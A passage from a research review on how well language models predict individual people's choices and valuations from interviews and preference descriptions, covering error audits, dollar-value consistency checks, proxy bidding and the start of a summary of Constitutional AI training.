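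It's less clear whether the predictions were weak because of the statements or the interpreter. A simple regression on the same records explained 15.4% of the variation between people, almost three times as much as the model did, so the records held more information than the model used. But the regression had learned from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting, and the model never saw those answers. A reader can't learn from one person's file which facts tend to go with which answers.

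The same reservation applies to the item mean, which requires a survey of other people and so isn't available for a question nobody has asked before. A model that comes within a few points of the item mean without such a survey is useful for estimating what a population thinks. That result doesn't show that the model captures what is specific to one person, which matters much more for an agent that votes on that person's behalf.

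Training on human answers widened the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions from 63% to 93% of the spread of human answers, so the simulated population looked much more lifelike. But the trained model captured less of what was specific to each person and question, 1.7 points of the variation instead of 4.3.

### Follow-up questions against fixed ones

Neither Peng and colleagues nor Ahn and colleagues used interviews, so a defender of interviews could say that questionnaires are the wrong kind of statement. Deng, Liu and colleagues tested interviews directly in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026). They criticise Park and colleagues for using an interview that covered many of the same subjects as the survey, including politics and family background. They also point out that no group answered a fixed set of questions without follow-ups, so nobody can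 tell whether the adaptive questioning contributed anything.

Their preregistered experiment randomly assigned American homeowners to one of two spoken interviews about buying windows and doors. In one, 139 people talked to an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions. In the other, 154 people recorded answers to fixed questions on the same topics. Everyone then rated two mailers and two commercials and ranked two sets of three marketing claims, none of which had come up in the interviews. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted these responses.

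The follow-ups produced longer answers (an average of 952 words versus 609) and covered more themes in three of the four parts of the interview. Across all participants, they revealed 238 distinct customer needs, compared with 188 without follow-ups. But the predictions were equally accurate. In both groups, the average error on the five-point ratings was 1.03 points, and the model put 67% of the pairs of claims in the right order in the rankings, where chance would give 50%.

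With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a small difference, and the tests covered subjects far from those discussed in the interviews. Both types of interview did only slightly better than demographics, by less than a tenth of a point on the ratings. Even that gain may not have come from the interviews, because the fuller twins also received answers to questionnaires on traits such as price consciousness. The experiment had no retest or majority baseline either.

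Deng and colleagues then looked for the source of the errors. Participants and their twins had both explained their ratings and rankings. A judge model scored how far each participant's reasons could be traced to the interview and, separately, how closely the twin's reasoning resembled the participant's. Higher scores on each measure were associated with better predictions of ratings and rankings. Roughly, weak links to the interview suggest a specification failure, and low resemblance suggests an interpretation failure. The two overlap, though, because a twin is unlikely to share a reason that the participant never mentioned in the interview. The twins also reasoned more analytically about the mailers and commercials than the participants, who tended to react to what they saw.

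When the researchers also gave the model the person's response to one commercial or mailer, its average error in predicting the response to the other fell from 1.03 to 0.85 points. This one relevant example reduced the error more than the whole interview did. When they gave it the person's own explanation of the response it was trying to predict, the error was still 0.74 points, and it still put about one in five pairs of claims in the wrong order. Some of those errors must be misreadings or noise in people's ratings, although a short explanation can also fit more than one rating.

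### The case for the interviews

Park and colleagues address several of these criticisms in the current version of their paper. They report the majority baseline, which the predictions from the interview clearly beat. With interview and survey answers together, the predictions get two thirds of the way from that baseline to the retest ceiling. Park and colleagues also repeated some of Peng and colleagues' tests. With demographics alone, the predictions matched those of a model given no information about the person 75% of the time and matched the person's own answers 61% of the time. With interview and survey answers, they matched that model's predictions 64% of the time and the person's answers 73% of the time.

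The simulated population also became more realistic. The spread of its answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread. Demographics-only simulations exaggerated the effects in the five experiments by a median factor of 8.2. The fuller simulations reduced this to 4.9, which is still far too high.

The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups fell from 7.9 points with demographics to 5.2 with the interview and survey answers, no larger than the gap in how consistent those groups' own answers were. Most of the drop came from the survey answers. With the interview alone, the gap was 6.9 points, not reliably different from the gap with demographics, and the gap between racial groups widened by 1.8 points.

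These results are strong evidence that a model can learn something about individuals from what they say. They don't yet refute the sceptics, because the tests were much easier. The interview had covered the subjects of the GSS questions, and in the combined condition the model could also use a person's answers to neighbouring questions, such as their view of sex between young teenagers when predicting their view of sex before marriage. Ahn and colleagues also found that results depended on subject matter. Their model captured 13.4 points of question-specific variation on items about support for policies and only 0.4 points on the other items.

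A decisive comparison would ask the same people both camps' questions. Participants would give either an adaptive interview or a fixed one of equal length, then answer questions both close to the interview's topics and far from them, and answer them all again later. The score would be the share of each person's lasting difference from the average that the model predicts.

Park and colleagues already have most of the data for the nearby questions. For GSS questions with ordered answers, they report a correlation of 0.64 between the combined simulation's answers and the participants' answers, compared with 0.76 between the participants' first answers and their retest answers. If they calculated the correlation separately for each question, as is usual, shared averages cannot explain the 0.64, and it is far above Peng and colleagues' 0.197. Nobody has run the same test on distant questions with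 two-hour interviews.

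## Tracing wrong predictions back to the interview or the model

Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews helped a model predict survey answers, while Deng and colleagues' shorter ones barely helped a model predict reactions to advertising. Neither study examined each wrong prediction to see what the interview contained and how the model used it. Su and colleagues did this for 453 errors and concluded that in 85% of them, the interview contained nothing that would have pointed a careful reader to the right decision, which would make these specification failures. That figure is uncertain because it also includes errors caused by people's own inconsistency, and because only models sorted the errors.

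### Interviews and dilemmas

The participants were 46 adults, mostly in their twenties, about half of them in North America and half in China. A model interviewed each of them for about an hour. It asked ten open questions on subjects such as fears, coping with stress and boundaries in relationships, then a few that depended on the person's earlier answers. Three participants gave answers that a model had rewritten or summarised, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

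Participants also reported their personality type, filled in a Big Five questionnaire and answered 25 questions about difficult situations. In 17 of these questions they chose a response, for example to a friend who keeps cancelling plans. In seven they gave a rating, and in one a ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5 then predicted the 25 answers from different parts of the interview.

The last 26 people to join also answered a fixed set of follow-up questions, so the researchers could compare adaptive and fixed follow-ups on the same people. Deng and colleagues had compared adaptive follow-ups with no follow-ups, in separate groups.

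| What the prediction was based on | All 46 participants | The last 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Full interview, with adaptive follow-ups | 40.0% | 40.2% |
| Ten main answers and fixed follow-ups | – | 39.4% |
| Ten main answers only | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| A model's summary of the interview | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% | 36.5% |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% | 42.6% |

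GPT-5 was about as accurate with the interview as it was knowing nothing about the person, and always guessing the most common answer was slightly more accurate than either. Adaptive follow-ups gave higher accuracy than fixed ones for 12 of the 26 participants and lower accuracy for the other 14.

With 46 people, the study could have missed a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the full interview's advantage over no information runs from −2.4 to +4.1 points, which makes a gain close to the ten points from Park and colleagues' interviews unlikely. Those interviews were closer to the questions used to test them.

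The result also doesn't seem limited to GPT-5. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, an open model from another company, scored 35.7% with the full interview and 37.2% without any information. On the seven rating questions, the interview may have made GPT-5's predictions worse. GPT-5 came within one point of the participant's answer 81% of the time without the interview and 68% of the time with it, perhaps because the interview moved its predictions away from the middle of the scale.

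An earlier version of the paper, based on only the first 20 participants, reported more favorable results for follow-up questions. GPT-5 was right 45.5% of the time when it cited an answer to a follow-up as evidence, compared with 39.3% when it cited only the ten main answers. This suggested that follow-ups help whenever the model uses them.

The larger study showed a similar gap, 44.5% against 39.7%. But when Su and colleagues tested always guessing the most common answer on the same two sets of predictions, it scored 47.5% and 40.2%. GPT-5 had been citing follow-ups in cases that were easier to predict anyway, so the gap isn't evidence that the questions worked.

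### Sorting 453 errors

On the 17 questions with a choice of responses, GPT-5 made 782 predictions from the full interviews and got 453 wrong. For each prediction, it gave a short explanation and, where it could, a quotation from the interview. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then audited each error by working through a series of questions, with access to the participant's real answer.

Suppose a participant would stop making plans with a friend who keeps cancelling, but GPT-5 predicts that they would talk it over. The auditor first checks whether any passage in the interview would materially change how likely a careful reader thinks any of the options is. If none would, the error is an "elicitation gap" and the audit of that error ends. If one would, the auditor looks at how GPT-5 handled that passage.

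| What went wrong | What this could look like in the example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| The interview contains no passage that helps to decide | The participant said only that friendship matters to them | 385 (85.0%) |
| GPT-5 missed the passage | The participant said they drop people who let them down, and GPT-5 never mentions it | 17 (3.8%) |
| GPT-5 found the passage but didn't use it | GPT-5 quotes the remark, then decides on general grounds | 20 (4.4%) |
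| GPT-5 used the passage and drew the wrong conclusion | GPT-5 takes the remark to mean that the participant would confront the friend | 31 (6.8%) |

An elicitation gap is a specification failure, and the other 68 errors are interpretation failures. This split is probably more reliable than how the 68 are subdivided, which depends on GPT-5's explanations. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so a passage the model never mentions could still have influenced the answer.

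In all 31 errors of reasoning, GPT-5 predicted that people would behave well. It predicted that participants would talk things through with the unreliable friend, but they preferred to withdraw or set a boundary. In a legal case with too little evidence, it predicted that they would follow procedure and release the suspect, while some chose a more cautious course. When obligations conflicted, it predicted that participants would find a way to honor all of them, but they picked one.

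GPT-5 cited evidence for 434 of the 453 wrong predictions. In 366 of those 434 cases, the auditor found nothing in the whole interview that helped to decide between the options. So GPT-5 had usually cited something true about the person that didn't bear on the choice. A quotation from someone's statement is weak evidence that the statement was sufficient to make the decision, though it may make the decision look well supported.

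### Auditing without the answers

An auditor who already knows the participant's answer can judge the evidence with hindsight. Suppose the participant spoke warmly about loyalty. Before seeing the answer, the auditor might take this as a reason to predict that the participant would talk to the friend. After learning that the participant dropped the friend, the same auditor may decide the remark was never relevant and record an elicitation gap.

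The audit also covered only wrong predictions. If the interviews were just as uninformative in the cases GPT-5 got right, missing evidence would not explain why it got the others wrong.

Su and colleagues therefore ran a second audit, in which Claude Opus 5.5 read the interviews without seeing the participants' answers. It covered all 782 cases, whether the prediction was right or wrong. For each one, the auditor recorded whether the interview contained related evidence, how strong it was and which response it favoured. When the auditor accidentally saw one participant's answers, the researchers discarded that pass and started again.

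The auditor found related evidence in 404 cases (52%), but most of it was weak. In 287 cases it was an indirect sign of the person's disposition, and in 108 it was a value or habit that clearly applied. Only nine cases had an explicit statement about the kind of situation in question.

The evidence was also misleading in most cases. It pointed to the participant's own answer 35% of the time, whereas ignoring the interview and guessing the most common answer would have been right 48% of the time in the same cases.

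The 52% and the 85% are compatible because the audits applied different tests. A remark can be related to a dilemma without materially changing the odds, and a remark that favours the wrong response doesn't give a reader what they need to reach the right one. The second audit also makes it less likely that a better interpreter would have corrected many of the predictions. Claude Opus 5.5, which is much newer than GPT-5, also did badly when it relied on the interviews.

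GPT-5's correct predictions don't seem to depend much on the interviews either. It was right in 43% of the cases where the blind auditor had found evidence and 41% where the auditor had found none. Many of the correct predictions were probably popular answers that GPT-5 would have guessed anyway.

### Errors that no interview could prevent

Su and colleagues never asked participants to answer the dilemmas a second time, so the study has no retest ceiling. This directly affects the 85%. If a participant chose a response carelessly, or would have chosen differently a week later, the interview probably contains nothing that predicts that choice. The auditor would then record an elicitation gap, even though no interview question could have closed it.

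The same category includes answers that contradict what the participant said about their own values, though the auditor flagged only nine. The participant may have described themselves wrongly, which would be a specification failure, or may have lapsed when answering the dilemma.

The questionnaire offers an indirect check because five pairs of questions raised much the same issue in different forms, with the options in a different order or the scale reversed. In one pair, an equal split was option A in one question and option C in the other. Participants took the same stance on both questions only 33% of the time, while random answers would have matched about 29% of the time. GPT-5 predicted matching stances 48% of the time when given the full interview and 60% when given no information.

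Some of the pairs may have been less alike than the researchers intended. A person can favour an equal split in one situation and not in another without being inconsistent. Taken at face value, the result would mean that the answers were mostly noise and that nobody could have predicted them, but this is less likely. The study can't show which explanation is right, and either would be a problem for it, because the researchers wrote the dilemmas themselves.

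Studies of kidney allocation give a better idea of how often people change their minds about moral choices. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time on controversial pairs, compared with 1% or less on three pairs designed to be easy.

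*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with 404 people, found rates between 6% and 20%, again higher for harder comparisons. Some participants appeared to simplify how they decided over the sessions, while others varied without any clear direction.

These rates allow a rough test of the 85% figure. Suppose people depart from their usual answer 20% of the time on the dilemmas too. An interpreter that always predicted each person's usual answer would still get about 156 of the 782 cases wrong. Even if all 156 were among the 385 elicitation gaps, 229 gaps would remain. That is more than three times the number of interpretation failures, but the share of errors traced to the interview would fall from 85% to about half.

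The true rate could be higher than 20%, because the kidney studies offered only two options and described each patient with a few facts, whereas the dilemmas left people to imagine more of the details. Retesting the same 46 people would have given a measured rate instead of a guess.

### Two auditors with similar blind spots

A second auditor, OpenAI's Codex, repeated both audits. The two auditors agreed only moderately on the causes of errors, and most of their disagreements were over errors that Codex reclassified as elicitation gaps. It reclassified 39% to 47% of the errors in each of the three interpretation categories this way, which raised the share of gaps to 90.5%. In the blind audit, Codex found related evidence in 46% of cases, and this evidence pointed to the participant's own answer 34% of the time.

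Agreement between two models would be more convincing if they made different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested this by having models pick the better of two answers. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

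Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For two judges with ρ = 0.56, the result is 2 / 1.56, or about 1.3. Reading interviews is a different task, so this figure is only a guide to how much the second auditor adds.

Shared blind spots are a particular problem for the error tree because the interpreter, like the auditors, is a language model. If a participant hinted at their answer and GPT-5 missed the hint, the auditors may have missed it too. They would then have recorded an elicitation gap when the cause was a misreading, and the 85% would be too high. Shared blind spots may be more likely with Codex, which comes from the same company as GPT-5.

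People checked only GPT-5's descriptions of its own predictions. Three annotators reviewed 120 of its explanations from the first group of participants and agreed with 88% of its labels for the source of its evidence and its type of reasoning. They did not look for better evidence elsewhere in the interview. The result would be much more trustworthy if people reread even a hundred of the supposed elicitation gaps.

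### Traits without decision rules

The interviews contained some useful information about the participants. GPT-5 also used them to guess each person's type under Myers-Briggs, a popular scheme that sorts people into 16 personality types. It named two types per person, and the guess counted as correct if either matched the one the participant reported. GPT-5 was right for 15 of the 46 participants when it had only the ten main answers, and for 25 when it also had the adaptive follow-ups.

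The same follow-ups improved accuracy on the dilemmas by only half a percentage point. Su and colleagues conclude that a general interview shows what somebody is like but not the rules they use to decide in particular situations. This is plausible, since knowing that a person is warm and sociable doesn't tell you how many cancelled dinners they will put up with, or whether an old friend gets more chances than a new one.

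The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than for the second. The follow-ups did not measurably improve predictions of the Big Five traits, which GPT-5 only had to rate as high or low. The researchers also didn't test how well GPT-5 guesses personality types without an interview, so the 25 correct guesses have no proper baseline. Still, the improvement from 15 to 25 suggests that GPT-5 got some information from the follow-ups rather than ignoring them.

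Longer interviews of the same kind don't look promising, because the length of a participant's transcript had no detectable relation to accuracy. One of the researchers, who had also been a participant, asked an assistant with months of memory of their conversations to predict the 25 answers. It got 39% right, while GPT-5 got 50% with no information and 63% with the interview. This test involved only one person, and the assistant had already seen some of the study's materials.

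### Asking about closer situations

As a remedy, Su and colleagues propose asking people about situations close to the decisions the model will have to make, though they have not tested this. An interviewer might ask what the participant did the last time a friend let them down, instead of asking about boundaries in general.

Other results suggest that knowing some of a person's responses could help a model predict others. Deng and colleagues found that a person's response to one commercial or mailer improved the prediction for the other by more than the whole interview had. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 patients' answers to sample questions about treatments. Its accuracy in predicting their other choices rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

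But a model may not be able to use such answers even when they contain enough information. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which 132 people each made 40 choices between kidney patients. Eight language models predicted 20 of each person's choices from the other 20.

| Predictor | Accuracy without the person's choices | Accuracy with 20 of them |
|---|---|---|
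| Eight language models | 54–64% | 51–64% |
| Decision tree fitted to the 20 choices | – | 77% |
| Small neural network fitted to the 20 choices | – | 82% |

The small network learned only from the 20 choices and got 18% of the rest wrong, so those choices contained enough information to predict most of the others. The language models' errors beyond that 18% were therefore largely failures of interpretation. The task did favor the network, because the patients differed only in age, drinking and number of dependents, and a situation like a falling-out with a friend is harder to reduce to three numbers.

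The models are also old now. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained the most from the examples, improved from 58% to 64%, and current models may do better. If they don't, closer questions would turn some specification failures into interpretation failures without making many more predictions correct. Researchers could test this by running new interviews with closer questions and sorting the errors the same way, this time with a retest and human auditors.

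## Turning a described preference into dollar values

Choosing a flight for someone from 900 itineraries means repeatedly weighing a cheaper ticket against a longer trip. Some systems use a model to turn the person's description of what they want into numbers, then use an ordinary algorithm to search for the highest-scoring option.

Once a model has put dollar values on a person's wishes, researchers can check its consistency without asking the person anything, because values reached in two different ways should agree. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran such checks on six models in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. The values often disagreed, sometimes by enough to change which option a system would pick.

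### Utility and willingness to pay

*Utility* is a number for how much a person wants an option, so they would choose the option with the highest utility. It has no natural unit, but it can be expressed in dollars as *willingness to pay*, the most money a person would give for an item. If a traveller would pay up to $400 for a certain flight, the flight is worth $400 to them.

An offer is an item with a price attached. The usual assumption is:

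utility of an offer = value of the item − price

A flight worth $400 to the traveller and priced at $300 has a utility of $100, its value minus its price. Economists call this *quasi-linear* utility. It treats every dollar as equally important, however much the person has already spent. That is reasonable for small purchases but not for someone close to their budget limit.

### From a description to a choice

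*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a single written description of a person's preferences in two ways. In the first, a model gives each measurable feature a weight, such as how much price counts against duration. A program scores every option with these weights and shows the model the winner, and the model then adjusts the weights. In the second, the model picks the best option from each of 24 random batches and then the best of those winners.

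The weights can also cause interpretation failures. In a test with headphones, the shopper's description set a strict budget and required certain features. A weighted sum can't enforce a firm limit, because enough battery life will always make up for a price over budget. When the researchers removed the firm requirements from the description, the weighted method did much better, while the batch method did about as well as before.

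For each task, one experienced person wrote the description and ranked 11 to 16 options as reference answers. Other people then read the same description and made choices, many of which were not among the ranked options. The models' choices were among them more consistently. There were only four human choices per task, but their spread suggests that the descriptions allowed several readings, so some of the models' errors were probably specification failures.

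*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lets the person comment freely on trial results, such as simulated crash tests of car designs. A model uses the comments to judge which result the person would prefer in each of many pairs. A statistical procedure fits a utility function to these judgments and proposes the next designs. In early rounds, one comment could be more useful than 8 to 16 direct comparisons by the person. The system worked less well when the model scored each result from 0 to 1 instead of comparing pairs.

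The same language model also played the "person" in these tests, working from a description of the true utility function. Its comments were probably clearer and more complete than a real engineer's would be.

Neither system asks for dollar amounts, but *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) does. For example, it has a model estimate how many Swiss francs a new user would pay to save an hour of travel. The system starts with these estimates and corrects them as the user makes real choices.

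### Two checks on the dollar values

Ford and colleagues wrote nine short descriptions of what someone wants, three each for flights, apartments and hotels. They then asked the models two types of question. In item questions, they showed an item without a price and asked for the most this person would pay for it. In pair questions, they showed two offers and asked how much the second one's price would have to change for the person to like both equally. A positive answer means the second offer is better, because it could cost more and still match the first.

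The item-versus-pair check compares the two types. Suppose a model says that the person would pay up to $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and that the flights cost $300 and $360. The second offer should then be better by:

(500 − 360) − (400 − 300) = $40

If the model's answer to the pair question is −$20, it is off by $60, or 18% of the mean price. This error also reverses the choice, since a booking system would buy the second flight if it used the item values but the first if it used the pair answer.

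The path check uses only questions that compare two offers. If moving from the first offer to a third is worth $70, and moving from the third to the second loses $30, then comparing the first two directly should again give $40.

The full set had 60 item questions and 240 pair questions. Each model answered every question 15 times in separate conversations, and the researchers compared the averages. They counted a check as failed only if the gap was too large to be random variation. They counted a choice as reversed only if the two estimates clearly favoured opposite offers.

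They also searched for the item values that came closest to explaining all of a model's answers about one description. The "lack of fit" in this table is the typical gap that remained, as a share of the mean price.

| Model | Lack of fit, flights | Lack of fit, apartments | Lack of fit, hotels | Item-versus-pair checks failed | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
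| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

For flights and apartments, a single set of values comes within 1.6% to 6.1% of the price, which may be close enough for many purposes. For hotels, the gap is 18.9% to 44.9%. The hotel questions gave only a rating, from half a star to five stars, and prices from $100 to $1,000 a night. The hotel fit was also less flexible, because it used three values to fit 23 average answers, while the other tasks used about 20 values to fit 38 or 39. But if the contradictions were otherwise random and equally large across tasks, this difference in flexibility would make the gap only about a third larger.

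Larger gaps in dollars did not lead to more reversed choices. Across the six models, answers to the two types of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 12 of 108 flight comparisons and 1 of 72 hotel comparisons. Reversals were probably rarer for hotels because one offer was usually much better than the other.

Qwen failed the fewest checks, but this doesn't make it the most consistent model. Its lack of fit for hotels was the largest of all. Its answers probably varied more between repeats, which makes real contradictions harder to tell from chance.

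The path checks failed less regularly, in 6.2% to 68.8% of cases depending on the model, and the failures rarely reversed a choice. In a small extra test with four paths, the error grew as the researchers divided the same change into more steps. It averaged between 0.5% and 8.3% of the price with two steps, and between 10.5% and 36.2% with sixteen. A system that adds up many small comparisons could therefore end up far from the model's direct answer.

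### Whether a vague description is an excuse

One of the flight descriptions includes the statement "Keeping the fare low is my main priority." Nobody could tell from this whether the person would pay $400 or $500 for a particular flight. If the model's dollar values are wrong for that person, the cause may well be a specification failure. But a vague description alone doesn't explain why the model's answers contradict each other.

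A careful reader could consider all the kinds of traveller who might have written the description and report the average value across them. Because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, this reader's answers would pass both checks no matter how little the description revealed.

A reader who reports medians has no such guarantee. Suppose the description fits three kinds of traveller equally well:

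| Traveller | Value of first flight | Value of second flight | Advantage of second offer at $300 and $360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | $440 | −$20 |
| B | $300 | $500 | +$140 |
| C | $500 | $540 | −$20 |
| Median | $400 | $500 | −$20 |
| Average | $400 | $493 | +$33 |

The median values of the flights imply that the second offer is better by $40, but its median advantage is −$20, which implies that it is worse. These are the same contradictory answers as in the earlier example, even though this reader made no mistake. The averages agree, since the average values give the second offer an advantage of (493 − 360) − (400 − 300) = $33, which is also its average advantage.

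A model asked for one dollar amount might well give something closer to a median, so some of the failures that Ford and colleagues found could come from a defensible way of handling uncertainty. To test this, researchers could ask the models explicitly for averages, or add dollar figures to the descriptions, and see whether the contradictions shrink. Whatever the result, an algorithm that fits a single utility to both types of answer would be treating two different quantities as the same.

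A person with a tight budget could also break the quasi-linear assumption, and then even perfectly accurate answers might fail the checks.

### People contradict themselves too

Human choices and valuations are also inconsistent. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) reanalyzes experiments in which the same people both chose between gambles and valued them. In 80% of the comparisons, people favored the safer option more in their choices than in their valuations.

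Ford and colleagues accept this point. They tested only models, so nobody knows whether the models contradict themselves more than people would if asked about the same flights and hotels. They suggest running the same test on people.

Even if the rates were similar, the models' contradictions might not occur in the same places as the person's. People can also notice that two of their answers conflict and reconsider, while an algorithm acts on the answer to whichever type of question its developer chose to ask.

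### Consistent answers can still be wrong

A model that always answered with the typical market price would pass both checks without using the description, so passing them would not show that a model understands anyone. To measure accuracy, researchers need to compare a model's answers with real people's decisions.

*Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) used data from 522 Koreans in their thirties, who had said what they would pay for an art exhibition and a concert if they could name their own price. Three older models received a profile of each person with up to 65 items, including their income, education and interest in the arts. The models predicted the exact amount in 4% to 22% of cases, and in 16% to 34% when they also saw the person's real answers to earlier questions, such as whether they would attend at the regular price. Exact matching is a strict test for sums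 of money because a near miss counts the same as a large error. The models did better at identifying which characteristics went with paying more across the group.

Yes-or-no purchase decisions look easier to predict. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), digital twins agreed with real people on 83.9% of product-pricing items, but that may be no better than always guessing the most common answer.

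Another approach is to infer the amounts from a model's choices. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had three models make 240 choices between hotel rooms on a user's behalf, then calculated how much extra the choices implied the models would pay for features such as a harbour view. The amounts were generally higher than in an earlier study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. They fell when the user was a student on a budget and rose when an employer was paying, so the models responded to the description. But the users were invented, so no one could confirm that the changes were the right size.

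Arcanjo and colleagues ran the broadest test against real decisions, using seven datasets of people's choices, six from surveys and one from records of real trips. An open model, Qwen3-32B, estimated how much people would pay for each feature, or rated the features where prices made no sense. The researchers converted these estimates into predictions for 100 people per dataset, before the system had seen any of those people's choices.

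| Choice | No information | Model, task description only | Model, with the person's profile | Fitted to other people's choices and profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| Trips in London | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, United States | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or gasoline car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
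| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

The model's estimates clearly beat the baseline in the first column, although that baseline is weak and falls below random guessing for both travel datasets. Most of the improvement came from the model's knowledge of the task. Adding the person's profile improved accuracy in three datasets, but accuracy was one to four points lower with it in the other four. The profiles mostly listed facts such as age, income and the purpose of a trip, so the results might differ for people who had described what they wanted.

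Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated that a company would have to survey about 6 to 40 people to match the quality of the model's predicted probabilities. The model was also very overconfident. In one dataset, the researchers had to widen its stated ranges about 16-fold before the system could learn from them efficiently.

In this design, a poor starting estimate does limited harm because the user's own choices soon outweigh it. After a single real choice, starting from the model's estimate was no more accurate than starting from no information in three of the datasets. Methods that work from one written description have no later choices to correct a poor estimate.

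### Bidding for someone in an auction

Dollar values matter most directly when a program uses them to bid. In a *combinatorial auction*, people bid on bundles of items, since a tablet may be worth more to someone who also gets the matching pencil. Six items make 63 possible bundles, and few bidders would want to price each one. A *proxy* is a program that questions the bidder and then bids for them.

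*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) compares a traditional proxy with several that use a language model. The traditional proxy asks what a particular bundle is worth, or whether the bidder would prefer a different bundle at the current prices, and bids using only the values it learns this way. A model-based proxy can also guess the values of other bundles from the conversation. It multiplies these guesses by 0.75 to avoid bidding more than the bidder would pay.

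The researchers measured *efficiency*, the total value bidders place on what they receive divided by the highest total any allocation could achieve. The traditional proxy needed ten exchanges with each bidder to reach 75%. The proxy that guessed needed four, and one that also began with an open question needed two. A hybrid switched to the traditional questions after ten rounds and gradually discarded its guesses, so it kept most of the early speed and still found the best allocation.

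Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues studied a similar method for allocating university courses and reported efficiency gains of up to 20% (*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, 2025).

All 27 bidders in the auctions were simulated. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each one, with dollar values for some bundles and rules for pricing the rest, then converted that description into a fixed value for every bundle. The researchers therefore had perfect reference answers, and the bidders were always consistent when they gave values or chose between bundles.

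This setting helps separate the two kinds of failure. Given the same complete descriptions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash produced values similar to those from another company's model. This agreement suggests that many of the proxies' errors concerned things they had not yet asked about.

### What simulated bidders leave out

Real bidders may not know what a bundle is worth to them until somebody asks, and may give a different figure the next day. They may also understate their values to try to pay less, whereas Huang and colleagues assume that everyone tells the truth. The success of the open question is the result least likely to carry over to real bidders. A simulated bidder can answer it from a description that already contains prices, but people in the GATE study left out much of what mattered when they described their own tastes. GPT-4o-mini also played both proxy and bidder, which made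 misunderstandings over wording unlikely.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Agents then traded for them without checking back, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought a person the same snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well, but if the interview never mentioned the first snowboard, this was a specification failure. A simulation that gives each bidder a fixed value for every item can't reproduce this failure, because the bidders have no other belongings that an interview could miss.

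Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people got a weaker model as their agent. The interviews were the same, so any difference had to come from the agent, though it could reflect bargaining skill as well as how the agent read the instructions. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65, and the weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

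The participants did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave the stronger model's deals an average of 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the two mixed markets, 11 preferred the results from the weaker one. Asking people whether they are satisfied is therefore a poor way to find out whether an agent got them a good price.

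## Applying written principles to a model's answers

AI companies also write down what they want, in constitutions or model specifications that set out how their models should behave with everyone. A language model reads these principles and uses them to judge answers that another model, or an earlier version of itself, wrote. Its judgments become training data, so misreading a principle even once can affect every later conversation with the trained model.

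### From a constitution to a training signal

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles for criticizing answers and 16 for comparing them.

In the first stage, a model that always tries to help answers provocative requests. When asked how to hack into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. The researchers then pick a principle at random and have the model use it to criticize and rewrite the answer. In this example, the criticism is that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy, and the new answer advises against it. The researchers collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts and trained a new model on the revised answers.

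In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each prompt. A feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and one randomly chosen principle, for example to prefer what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". It gives each answer a probability of being the better one, say 70% and 30%. These comparisons, together with 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness, train a *preference model* that can score any answer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers.

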